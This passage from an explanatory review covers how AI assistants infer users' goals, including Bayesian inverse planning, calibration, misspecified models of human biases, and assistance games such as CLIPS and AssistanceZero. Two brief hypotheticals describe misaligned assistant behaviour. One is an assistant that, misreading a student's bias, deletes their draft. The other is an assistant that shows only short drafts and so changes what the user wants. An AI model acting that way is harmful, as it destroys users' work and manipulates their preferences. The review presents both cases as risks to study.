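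Inspecting a trained network is possible but much harder. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to find Gemma's estimates of the user's preferences in its internal activity, then altered that activity to see whether its recommendations changed as the new preferences implied. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers responded correctly 77% of the time, while the version trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. Both figures give equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't. Altering the activity at a single point had no effect, so the researchers had to alter it across dozens of tokens and eight layers.

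Training the probes also required the Bayesian assistant's estimates as labels. A developer who wants to inspect a model's beliefs about why a user is editing a report wouldn't have such labels.

### Confidence that resembles people's

Two studies compared systems' confidence with human judgements. For AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues used the maze and food-truck experiments described earlier. They turned the animations into written captions and compared AutoToM's probabilities with the original participants' ratings. They gave other models the same captions and asked them to state their confidence in each possibility. The table shows correlations with people's judgements:

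| What the systems inferred | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the maze | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Desires at the food trucks | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Beliefs at the food trucks | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

In the maze, where the figure can see everything, both reasoning models agreed with people slightly more than AutoToM did. Structure made a difference only when the person couldn't see everything, so that observers had to infer beliefs as well as goals. The gap between AutoToM and GPT-4o is particularly informative because AutoToM runs on GPT-4o. But the gap doesn't come from structure alone, because GPT-4o stated its confidence as a number, while AutoToM calculated its own from many smaller judgements.

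*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studies statements about belief, such as "The player thinks the key is more likely to be in box 1 than box 2." Its system, LaBToM, was built for a version of the doors, keys and gems puzzle in which boxes hide some of the keys. A language model translates each statement into a formula about the player's probabilities. For example, a key "might" be in a box if the player thinks the probability is at least 0.2, and "must" be there if they think it is at least 0.95. Inverse planning then infers what the player probably believes from where they go and which boxes they open, and a program calculates how well the statement fits those beliefs.

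People wrote the statements, and nearly 200 others rated how likely a selection of them were to be true at different points in 20 puzzles. LaBToM's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average ratings. The best GPT-4o set-up reached 0.52, even though its prompt included a picture, a detailed account of the player's moves and people's ratings of other statements about the same puzzle. GPT-4o often gave scores of 0.8 or more to statements that people found unlikely. When the researchers removed false beliefs from LaBToM by assuming that the player already knew where the keys were, its correlation fell to 0.10.

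Ying and colleagues chose LaBToM's probability thresholds and β to match the same human ratings, which gave it an advantage. They report that the full model still beat the weakened versions when they deliberately gave it bad values, so this fitting probably doesn't fully explain its better results.

Another test relied less on agreement with ratings. It used 469 statements to check whether LaBToM gave each one a higher score for the puzzle it was written about than for similar puzzles in which the player moved differently. LaBToM did so about 70% of the time. GPT-4o did so 59% of the time for statements about the player's current beliefs and 38% for those about initial beliefs, with ties counted as failures. This shows that LaBToM's scores respond to the relevant evidence, but a system can pass this test and still produce estimates that are far too confident.

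### Why agreement with people isn't calibration

A system that agrees with people can share their mistakes, such as expecting others to be more rational than they are. Correlation also doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low. Suppose that three kinds of guess are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and an assistant gives them probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is 1, but every estimate is 20 points too high. If the assistant asked a question only when it was less than 80% sure, it would not ask about the second kind of guess, which is wrong 40% of the time.

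LaBToM's developers assume that people rate each statement as if it started with a 50% chance of being true. The scores therefore measure how strongly the player's actions support a statement and leave out its prior probability. That is reasonable for studying how people judge sentences, but an assistant also needs the prior probability, which made a large difference in the report example.

Few studies publish reliability diagrams for inferences about users' goals. The studies compared here mainly report accuracy, reward or correlations, and most of their users are simulated.

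AutoToM's preference for confident answers, described earlier, could also make it overconfident. This is an inference from its formula, not an experimental finding. Suppose a goal is really 70% likely and three models estimate its probability independently. Each is equally likely to estimate 55%, 70% or 85%, so each is right on average. If the system always picks the most confident estimate, it will choose 85% in 19 cases out of 27, and its average estimate will be 80%, which is 10 points too high even though none of the models is biased.

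The real effect could be smaller, because AutoToM's low threshold limits how long it searches, and a more confident model is sometimes better, as in Noor's case. It would be safer to compare models by the probability each assigns to the person's observed actions, as is normal in Bayesian statistics. MindZero's objective instead favors less confident estimates, because it rewards higher entropy.

### An experiment that would settle the question

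A fair test would need real users whose goals are known. Researchers could recruit people who already have a report to shorten. Before starting, participants could privately record why they are shortening it and what they believe its readers have already seen. They could choose from a list of goals or write their own, so the test includes goals a structured model leaves out.

Several assistants would then see the same document, request and edits. One would be a language model alone, with its probabilities taken from its token probabilities, the numbers it states, and how often it gives each answer when asked repeatedly. Another would use the language model to supply a structured model, and a third would be a model trained by Bayesian teaching. After every edit, each assistant would give a probability to every goal on the list and to "something else". All of them would use the same underlying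 language model, so that the advantage of a newer model isn't mistaken for the advantage of a better method.

The researchers should publish reliability diagrams as well as Brier scores and ECE, with separate results for users who were mistaken about something and for document types absent from the training data. They should also vary the number of training examples, because critics of structured methods predict that the advantage of structure will shrink as data grows. The test would have to be large, because with 100 independent predictions at 80%, chance alone gives the measured frequency a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 500, the standard error is still 1.8 points, and several predictions about the same user provide less information than the same number about different users.

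Researchers should also correct each assistant's probabilities using data from other users, for example by making them all less extreme by the same factor. If this made the language model as well calibrated as the structured one without making it less accurate, developers would have little reason to build a structured model for calibration. If the structured model were still better calibrated on new documents and with mistaken users, that would be much better evidence for it than any correlation with human judges.

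## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Bayes' rule compares only the explanations that a designer includes. If none of them describes how the user really decides, the structured model is misspecified. It will still calculate a posterior, which may be confident and wrong. More data doesn't necessarily correct the error, and can make it worse.

### Counting one decision three times

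Suppose the user in the report example deletes the plain-language summary, the glossary and a boxed introduction for non-specialists. Each time, they could have deleted an equally long technical passage instead. With β = 1 and the same values as before, each deletion has a probability of 0.5 under the page limit (G1) and 0.119 under the board (G2), so it is 4.19 times as likely under G1. An assistant that treats the deletions as three independent choices multiplies the odds by 4.19 three times, which gives 74 to 1, or a posterior of 0.99 for the page limit.

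But the user made only one decision, to remove everything in plain language. Once they had decided that, they would have made all three deletions under either goal, so the second and third provide no further evidence. The odds should be 4.19 to 1 and the posterior 0.81. If that one decision had removed ten such passages, an assistant that counted each deletion separately would have reached odds of about 1.7 million to 1.

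The mistake is also hard to undo. Suppose the user starts deleting technical passages and keeping plain ones. Each of these choices has a probability of 0.881 under G2 and 0.5 under G1, so it is only 1.76 times as likely under G2. The user would have to make eight such choices before the assistant considered the board more likely.

The assistant doesn't need to know that the deletions have a single cause. It can include this as a possibility, equally likely under both goals:

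| Prior probability of a single decision | Posterior for the page limit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.81 |

Even a 10% prior lowers the odds from 74 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

An assistant can also infer the wrong preferences when its model leaves out a mistake that people make repeatedly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. People often underestimate how long their work will take. An assistant whose model leaves this out, and assumes instead that the student overvalues short-term rewards, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

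The Boltzmann rule doesn't solve this, because it treats mistakes as random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over time, but when a student misses five deadlines for the same reason, all five are misleading in the same way.

### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an assistant can't learn a user's biases without further assumptions, however long it watches the user. The paper describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the actions, which depend on both the reward function and the planner.

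For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed actions. One such planner ignores the reward function and always does what the person did. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

Suppose a user can either delete a page or add one, and always deletes. Here are four explanations:

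| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| A shorter report | Picks the edit that helps most |
| A longer report | Picks the edit that helps least |
| Nothing in particular | Deletes pages whatever the goal |
| To delete pages for its own sake | Picks whatever is most rewarding right now |

All four predict the same edits to every document. But an assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to help by adding pages.

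Simplicity does not favour the first explanation over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the reward function and planner. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs. The third and fourth are close to the simplest possible, because every explanation has to reproduce the user's behaviour and these two add almost nothing to that.

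A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain much more detail, including which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour explanations that are useless for working out what the person wants.

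Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the sign reversal and the empty explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that realistic explanations are more complicated, and support this with informal arguments. The sign reversal can cause serious trouble even if the conjecture is false.

People routinely work out what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and they suggest building such assumptions into AI systems. For instance, a designer could assume that someone who types "oops" and undoes a deletion has made a mistake. The assistant could then use each "oops" as evidence about both the user's goal and how the user makes errors. Without that assumption,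 "oops" isn't evidence of a mistake, because someone who wanted the deletion could also type it.

But people don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational. "Oops" is easy to interpret, but it is harder to tell whether a user who has rewritten the introduction six times is being careful or putting off the rest of the report.

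### How much error an inference can tolerate

The impossibility result applies to an observer with no assumptions about how people decide. In practice, designers make assumptions, so they need to know how wrong these can be before the inferred goals become useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for the standard models in that field, which infers reward functions from behaviour. Skalse and Abate asked what a method would infer from unlimited data about someone who doesn't decide as the method assumes.

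They used two standards for the inferred reward function. The first requires it to lead to the same best course of action as the true reward function, and the second, which is stricter, requires it to rank every possible course of action correctly.

| Assumption about the person | Errors tolerated for the best course of action | Errors tolerated for the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | Fails even if the assumption is true |
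| Follows the Boltzmann rule | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |

If a user makes the best edit most often, but their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann rule, an assistant could still learn which edit is best, though it might be wrong about which is second best. A wrong β can greatly change the posterior after a single deletion, so it is harmless only with unlimited data.

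None of the standard models was robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less a person values later rewards) or to a wrong account of what the person's actions do. Suppose a user shortens the appendix because they wrongly think it counts towards the page limit. An assistant that assumes the user knows the rule has to explain the edits another way, for example by inferring that the user wants a short appendix.

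These results require exact agreement, but a nearly correct discount rate might lead to nearly correct goals. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) therefore measures how far apart the true and inferred reward functions are. It concludes that even a slightly wrong model of how the person decides can leave the inferred reward function far from the true one.

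Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they began with a similar negative result. They showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, any set of observations could come from a hypothetical person who almost exactly fits the assumed model but whose inferred reward function is badly wrong. Such a person is unlikely in real life, because they would have to differ from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to see.

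They then proved that the error stays small if behaviour changes smoothly enough with what people want:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. Halving it halves the limit on the error in the reward. The constant c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. Roughly, the condition means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems where it fails. But in their experiments with small grids and a lunar landing game, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward, even when the bias was derived from real players.

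Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't show whether the condition usually holds, and that squared error can be misleading. If a user slightly wants to keep a passage (a reward of 0.01) and the assistant infers that they slightly want to remove it (−0.01), the squared error is tiny, but the assistant will wrongly remove it.

The two groups' findings are compatible, because Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that cover every possible case, while Hong and colleagues look at the average error under a helpful condition. Improving the model of the user is probably worthwhile, but a designer can't assume that an almost correct model is safe. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a perfectly accurate model unrealistic except possibly in very narrow domains, and they cite work showing that an error about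 which options a person had can be catastrophic. In the report example, if the user didn't know that the report had an appendix, deleting the summary instead of the appendix is no evidence about the goal, and the posterior should stay at 0.5.

### A known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then tried to infer what each person wanted, using either the correct model of the bias or the Boltzmann rule. The Boltzmann rule made the inferences much worse, sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

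In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann rule, this counts as evidence that the person values the two about equally.

When the observer knew the bias, however, biased behaviour was often more informative about what a person wanted than rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who wanted to merge into another lane but differed in how much they cared about things such as speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way. Those who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged.

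There were four possible sets of preferences, so a guess with no evidence would give the true one a probability of 0.25. After watching a driver, the observer gave it a geometric mean probability of 0.50 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.44 for five steps and 0.25 for seven, the same as a guess. Similarly, a careful user might start by deleting a duplicated page whatever their goal, while a hasty user might start with the longest passage if they had a page limit, or the most technical one if they were writing for the board.

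The observer doesn't always need an exact model. In many of the simulations, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave better results than using the Boltzmann rule. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose one bias for each simulated person, while real users have several at once and the assistant isn't told which ones.

### Learning biases and limits on thinking

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around a grid, including some who gave in to nearby temptations and some who were overconfident about where their moves would take them. The network learned how these people turned goals into actions, and the researchers used it to infer their goals. A separate program then planned for the inferred goals. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward it earned:

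| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-optimal behaviour | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases from tasks with known goals first | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases with no such help | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. Without that assumption, the method failed almost completely.

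The network also planned imprecisely. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that ignored the biases, results improved for all six kinds of people who made no random mistakes, including the five with a bias. For most of the kinds who did make random mistakes, the exact calculation did much worse, earning only 9% for two of them. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning everything and using what psychologists already know. A further practical problem for editing reports is that few users would label their past edits with their true goals.

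Many apparent biases come from not thinking for long enough. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both how long people think and what they want. They illustrate this with someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. The Boltzmann rule can't explain this if the route to the orange star is no longer than the route to the blue one, because the rule depends only on how good an action is, not on how hard that is to work out.

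The method suits planning that improves step by step. A program that calculates what someone would do after 20 steps of thought also calculates the answers for 1 to 19 steps along the way, so comparing all of them takes little extra time. On a maze task, the method predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The test favoured the method because the simulated people planned exactly as it assumed.

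The gains with real people were much smaller. The method predicted 44.2% of chess moves when it grouped players by strength, compared with 43.8% for an existing approach. In a game where players described colours to each other, it did about as well as a Boltzmann model. The estimated thinking times made sense, since they were longer for stronger chess players and for games with more time per move. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide how much to infer from an edit. For example, a user who is rushing may have deleted the summary only because it was on the first page.

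Other methods model particular kinds of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends SIPS to people who pursue the wrong goal, make a poor plan or carry out a good plan badly. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) assumes people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about what their actions do, and infers those beliefs. It reports that this made estimates of people's intentions more accurate in simulations and in a study with 12 participants. The same approach could help with the user who thinks the appendix counts towards the page limit, if the assistant considers that mistake as a possibility.

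### Routines, and goals that aren't on the list

People often follow a routine without reconsidering their goal at every step. Jha and colleagues built a system called ROTE that represents these routines as short programs. A language model writes many Python programs that could explain what someone has done so far. Each program gives one next action a high probability and splits the small remainder among the other actions. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the programs, and favours shorter ones.

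This could solve the problem of the three deletions. The short program "delete every passage written in plain language" predicts all three, so the assistant has only one decision to explain.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents moved blocks or followed patrol routes, and in a household simulator. It was up to 50% more accurate than other methods. On the grid, it predicted real people's next moves about as well as other people did. ROTE also beat AutoToM, but AutoToM ran on models with at most 16 billion parameters in these tests, while its earlier results came from the much larger GPT-4o.

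People were still better than ROTE at predicting behavior in some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE also predicts only actions. It could correctly predict that the user will delete the next plain-language passage without indicating whether they have a page limit or think the board already has those passages. An assistant would still need a model of why someone would adopt that routine.

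Another repair is to add "some other goal" to the list. Suppose it has a prior of 0.1, the page limit and the board have priors of 0.45 each, and a user with some other goal chooses between the two deletions at random. If the assistant again counts the three deletions as independent, the posterior for the page limit is 0.81 instead of 0.99, and "some other goal" gets 0.18. More evidence of this kind can't raise the page limit's posterior above 0.82. But the board gets only 0.01, so if the user is writing for the board, the repair makes the assistant less confident in the wrong goal without making it more confident in the right one.

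The extra hypothesis is more useful when an action doesn't fit any listed goal. Suppose the user could make 20 edits and makes one that has a probability of only 0.001 under each listed goal, the page limit and the board. If a user with some other goal is equally likely to make any of the 20, this edit raises the probability of "some other goal" from 0.1 to 0.85. The assistant then has good reason to look for new explanations.

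The result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how someone with an unknown goal behaves, and none of the studies discussed here tests the idea on real users. Chan and colleagues found that relying on the prior can work better than inference with a wrong model of the person, which gives the idea some indirect support.

### Learned models have many of the same problems

Reward models rely on the Boltzmann rule too, so if raters consistently prefer longer drafts because they look more thorough, a reward model will learn that users want length. Collecting more ratings from the same people won't correct this.

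A network trained only to imitate behaviour doesn't have to separate goals from mistakes, but a developer who uses it to infer what someone wants does have to separate them. Language models may have an advantage because they learn from a vast amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour. This text probably contains many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider necessary. It also contains people's errors, such as expecting others to be more rational than they are.

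A language model that answers directly doesn't have to multiply a separate likelihood for each action. It might account for the three deletions having one cause, though it could also become more confident after each one. Mixed designs that multiply a language model's likelihoods can make the same mistake as the calculation above.

### When the user has not decided yet

All of these methods assume that the user has a goal or preference for the assistant to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges this assumption. It rejects the view that an AI system is aligned with a person when it satisfies their preferences as fully as possible, and argues that preferences aren't the basic description of people, the basic thing to learn from their behaviour or the basic standard for what an AI system should do.

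*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction. A user may have no view on how much technical detail the board should see until the assistant shows them two drafts. Before that, a probability of 0.81 that they want less detail is at best a prediction of what they will decide, because they don't have a preference yet.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) turned this idea into a model called CoPref, which divides a product's features into three kinds. For some features, people can state a preference when asked, such as a maximum price. For others, they can form a preference only after seeing examples. For the rest, such as a choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, they need an explanation first.

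In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, but the features they needed help with varied. They then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it doesn't show that these preferences would last.

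CoShop, the researchers' benchmark, tests whether language models can give this kind of help. A model talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then chooses one, using only the preferences they have formed so far. The right answer is something that a real person bought or rated highly. These are the results for three of the five models:

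| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |

The stronger models had more trouble establishing what the shopper wanted than searching for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but it averaged 27.6% with CoPref shoppers. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when shoppers could form any preference just by being asked, and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

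GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, had the highest average. It typically used all five turns and showed shoppers more examples than the other models did. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said. The models almost never explained technical features. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, its average rose from 36% to 46%, so better communication alone helped.

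These shoppers are simpler than real ones. They never forget or revise a preference, and one example or explanation is always enough. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, adds preferences that no product can satisfy and others that arise only when a particular option comes up.

CoShop's shoppers also discover preferences that the researchers chose before the conversation started. *Constructive Alignment* warns that an assistant judged only by whether it satisfies people's stated preferences could succeed by changing what they want, and CoShop can't test for this. Suppose an assistant predicts that a user has a page limit and then shows them only very short drafts. If the user comes to accept brevity as the goal, any calibration test based on the goal they report afterwards will count the prediction as correct.

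## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

An assistant that has estimated a user's goal still has to decide whether to edit the report, ask a question, or wait to see what the user does next. The best choice depends on how likely each possible goal is and how serious a mistake would be.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines this problem as what is now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The game extends a Markov decision process to two players and adds a set of possible goals and a prior over goals and starting states. The assistant always aims to benefit the person, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee rather than want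 coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the user and assistant can do as well as possible even if the assistant considers only the current state and the probability it assigns to each goal. The assistant therefore doesn't need to keep a record of the user's edits after using them to update these probabilities. Finding the best strategy is still hard, because the problem remains a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

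Sharing a reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies (paperclips, staples or one of each), and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. A person working alone would make two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects this behaviour learns only that the person prefers paperclips. If all preferences were equally likely beforehand, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each and the robot recognises this as a sign of a weak preference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gains 3.2 from the robot's work after giving up 0.04 on their own.

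Ordinary inverse planning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. But a user who knows the assistant is watching may delete one passage to show it what else to cut.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

The assistant can compare its options by their expected cost:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal) × cost of the action under that goal

Suppose an edit for the wrong goal wastes ten minutes of the user's time, an edit for the right goal wastes none, and a question takes one minute and always reveals the goal. If the assistant's best guess has probability p of being right, acting on it wastes 10 × (1 − p) minutes on average. The assistant should ask whenever this is more than one minute, which happens when p is below 0.9.

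| Probability that the guess is right | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.5 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| 0.81 | 1.9 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0.1 minutes | 1 minute | Act |

Poor calibration can lead an assistant to act when it should ask. An assistant that counts one decision as three independent deletions will report a probability of 0.99 when the evidence supports only 0.81. It will act because it expects to waste six seconds of the user's time on average, but the true average is 1.9 minutes, and a question would have taken one minute.

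The assistant should act without asking if its confidence that it has understood the user is above a threshold, which is 1 minus the ratio of the time a question takes to the time a mistake would waste. Suppose a question takes one minute. If the user can undo a wrong edit in two minutes, the assistant should act when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong edit would destroy 100 minutes of work, it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure.

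Waiting can be better than acting or asking immediately. Suppose the probability of a page limit is 0.81 and the user is about to choose between deleting a glossary and deleting an equally long technical table, with the same values as before and β = 1. There is a 43% chance that they will delete the glossary, which would raise the probability of a page limit to 0.95 and make acting worthwhile. If they delete the table instead, the probability will fall to 0.70 and the assistant should ask. The user then loses an average of 0.80 minutes, compared with 1 minute if the assistant asks immediately. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it delays the user by less than about 12 seconds.

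Asking a question doesn't always reveal what the user wants. A user who replies "just make it shorter" may have spent a minute answering without telling the assistant anything new. A question is also useless if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer. For example, it would remove a duplicate page either way.

### CLIPS

The fullest example of this approach is CLIPS, the assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Its main test is a version of the doors, keys and gems puzzle in which a person and a robot work together to reach one of four gems. The person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys, and the robot has to work out which one they mean.

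CLIPS models the person as a cooperative planner who works out a joint plan and expects the robot to do its part. This avoids a long chain of reasoning about what the person and the robot each think the other is thinking. The plan follows the Boltzmann rule, and CLIPS assigns probabilities to different values of β instead of choosing one.

The person may also describe part of the plan in words. CLIPS estimates how likely an instruction is under a given plan as follows:

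1. It simulates the next steps of the plan and picks out the important actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door.
2. It forms possible commands from small subsets of those actions, because people rarely describe a whole plan.
3. A language model, given a few examples of commands and their wording, estimates how likely the person's exact words are for each command.
4. CLIPS combines these estimates.

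The last step is:

P(instruction | plan) = Σ P(instruction | command) × P(command | plan)

CLIPS then uses the instruction and the person's actions to calculate a posterior over goals and plans. If the person seems to be heading towards a gem and only one of the red keys is useful for reaching it, that key becomes the most probable meaning of the instruction. If reaching the gem takes two red keys, CLIPS fetches both, even though the person asked for one.

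The robot must not treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose it has been standing still because it doesn't know how to help. If it counts this as evidence, it will infer that the person has a goal for which they need no help, and it will go on standing still. CLIPS therefore updates its probabilities only on what the person does and says, even though the joint plan predicts both players' actions. An editing assistant needs the same rule, or it will take its own cuts as evidence that the user wanted them.

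To choose an action, CLIPS calculates the expected cost of each option across all the goals and plans it has not ruled out. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors, and only one leads to both the blue and the green gem. CLIPS opens that one, which helps whichever gem the person wants. In the report example, the equivalent would be to remove the duplicated page first.

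The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 of these problems and compared it with the judgements of 100 people, who each did 15:

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Correlation with people's goal judgements | Length of plan relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | not tested |
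| People | 0.67 | | |

Guessing at random among the four gems would give 0.25, so the person's actions were nearly useless alone but helped a lot when combined with the instruction. No method could reach 1.00, because some problems didn't contain enough information to identify the goal.

The comparison with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, is weak evidence about current models. GPT-4V received only the final frame of each animation and no worked examples. In a household simulator, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the instruction alone. It could infer, for example, that someone who had put out three plates and asked for forks and knives wanted three of each.

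CLIPS has important limits. People wrote the rules of each environment by hand, and each set of goals was small, with either four gems or 6 to 12 household tasks. CLIPS enumerates every possible goal, so it couldn't handle many more. The person it helped was simulated and followed the kind of plan that CLIPS assumes.

CLIPS also can't ask questions. Its method for choosing actions assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. Under that assumption, taking time to ask about the goal has no benefit.

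### More goals than anyone could list

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plans.

A standard reinforcement-learning method, which learns by trial and error, failed at this. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions. It resembles AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go, except that AlphaZero is given the rules for winning.

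The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Simulations that planned well built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Simulations that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly. The best ones used planning guided by imitation, and the researchers needed just 18 recorded sessions from five people to build them. These are the results with one of these simulated people:

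| Assistant | Actions the person took | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Predicts the person's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to copy an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

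AssistanceZero is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals. But those goals were all arrangements of blocks, and the researchers gave each participant a house to build, so participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, treating a whole conversation as an assistance game, but they haven't tested this.

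People's goals can also change during a conversation. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to a changing set of goals that nobody lists in advance. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The paper's system, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals from the conversation, remove unlikely ones and rank the rest. It can rank them directly or by comparing them in pairs and counting how often each set wins.

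They tested GOOD on ten simulated shoppers and four simulated users of a household robot, against the same language model working from the full conversation. Another language model scored the results as percentages:

| Language model and method | Groceries | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, full conversation | 75.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GOOD with pairs | 80.4 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GOOD with direct ranking | 84.1 | 54.0 |
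| o4-mini, full conversation | 78.3 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini, GOOD with pairs | 82.7 | 69.2 |
| o4-mini, GOOD with direct ranking | 78.3 | 66.8 |

Keeping an explicit list of goals helped a great deal with the robot, where the language model alone often got stuck repeating itself. It helped much less with groceries, and direct ranking with o4-mini made no difference there. Human raters preferred GOOD in both settings. However, GOOD was slower, and one version averaged 54 minutes on a robot task that took the language model alone about 4 minutes.

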